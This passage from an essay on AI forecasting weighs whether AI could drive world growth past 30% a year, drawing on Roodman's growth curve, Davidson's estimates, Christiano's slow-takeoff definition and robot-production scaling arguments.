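The growth record is most useful for judging whether growth can accelerate. Davidson notes that growth of 0.3% a year was unprecedented in 1400, and so was growth of 3% around 1900. Anyone who ruled out unprecedented growth rates would have been wrong both times. Two or three such cases don't make another one likely, but they are enough to reject the argument that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened. This conclusion would hold even if Roodman's equation were wrong.

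The curve gives a rough estimate of how quickly growth would accelerate, which depends on how the acceleration starts. If growth climbs along the curve from 3%, it takes about 55 years to reach 30%. If the economy could jump to the 7% that the curve implied for 2020, it would take about 20 years. We can't determine from the fitted equation which would happen, because output and population rose together in the data, and no economy has ever suddenly become able to manufacture workers.

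The curve implies some warning before very fast growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On Roodman's curve, a four-year doubling would end about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling began. But the curve gives this warning because its equation is smooth, and growth driven by AI might be more abrupt.

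Evidence about production seems more useful here than a curve fitted to farming societies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human labour is the main limit on rapid industrial growth, and that this limit would disappear if AI could replace human guidance and robots could replace human hands. It considers a 100,000-fold rise in the total number of robots ever made, which would bring production to a billion robots a year. Factories now make about a tenth as many cars, but each car is roughly ten times as big and heavy as a humanoid robot. The rise amounts to nearly 17 doublings, so if each doubling cut the cost of a robot by 20%, as happened with solar panels, robots would end up costing about a fortieth as much as at the start.

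This shows that the quantities aren't absurd, but it doesn't show how long the expansion would take. Davidson mentions other evidence on speed, none of which depends on the value of B. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, about a third of the explosive rate, though by catching up with richer countries. Bacteria can double in ten minutes, so very fast growth is physically possible for some complex systems. Davidson thinks there is less than a 50% chance that regulation, slow experiments or some other bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admits to having spent very little time on the question.

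The curve helps least with when the acceleration will begin, because the forecaster has to supply the arrival date of AI. For example, if AI won't affect growth for another three decades, Davidson suggests adding about 30 years to his own model's median, which moves it from 2082 to about 2110.

Even a reliable date for explosive growth would not be enough to tell when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose we knew that world growth would first reach 30% in 2085. If growth climbed along the curve from 3%, AI would have to restart the loop in about 2030. If growth instead jumped straight to the curve's rate for an economy of that size, AI could restart the loop as late as 2081. The same equation and explosion date therefore allow arrival dates about 50 years apart. Kokotajlo adds that the last chance to influence how AI turns out may come several years before AI has any large effect on growth,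 so the most important date for planning might not show up in output figures.
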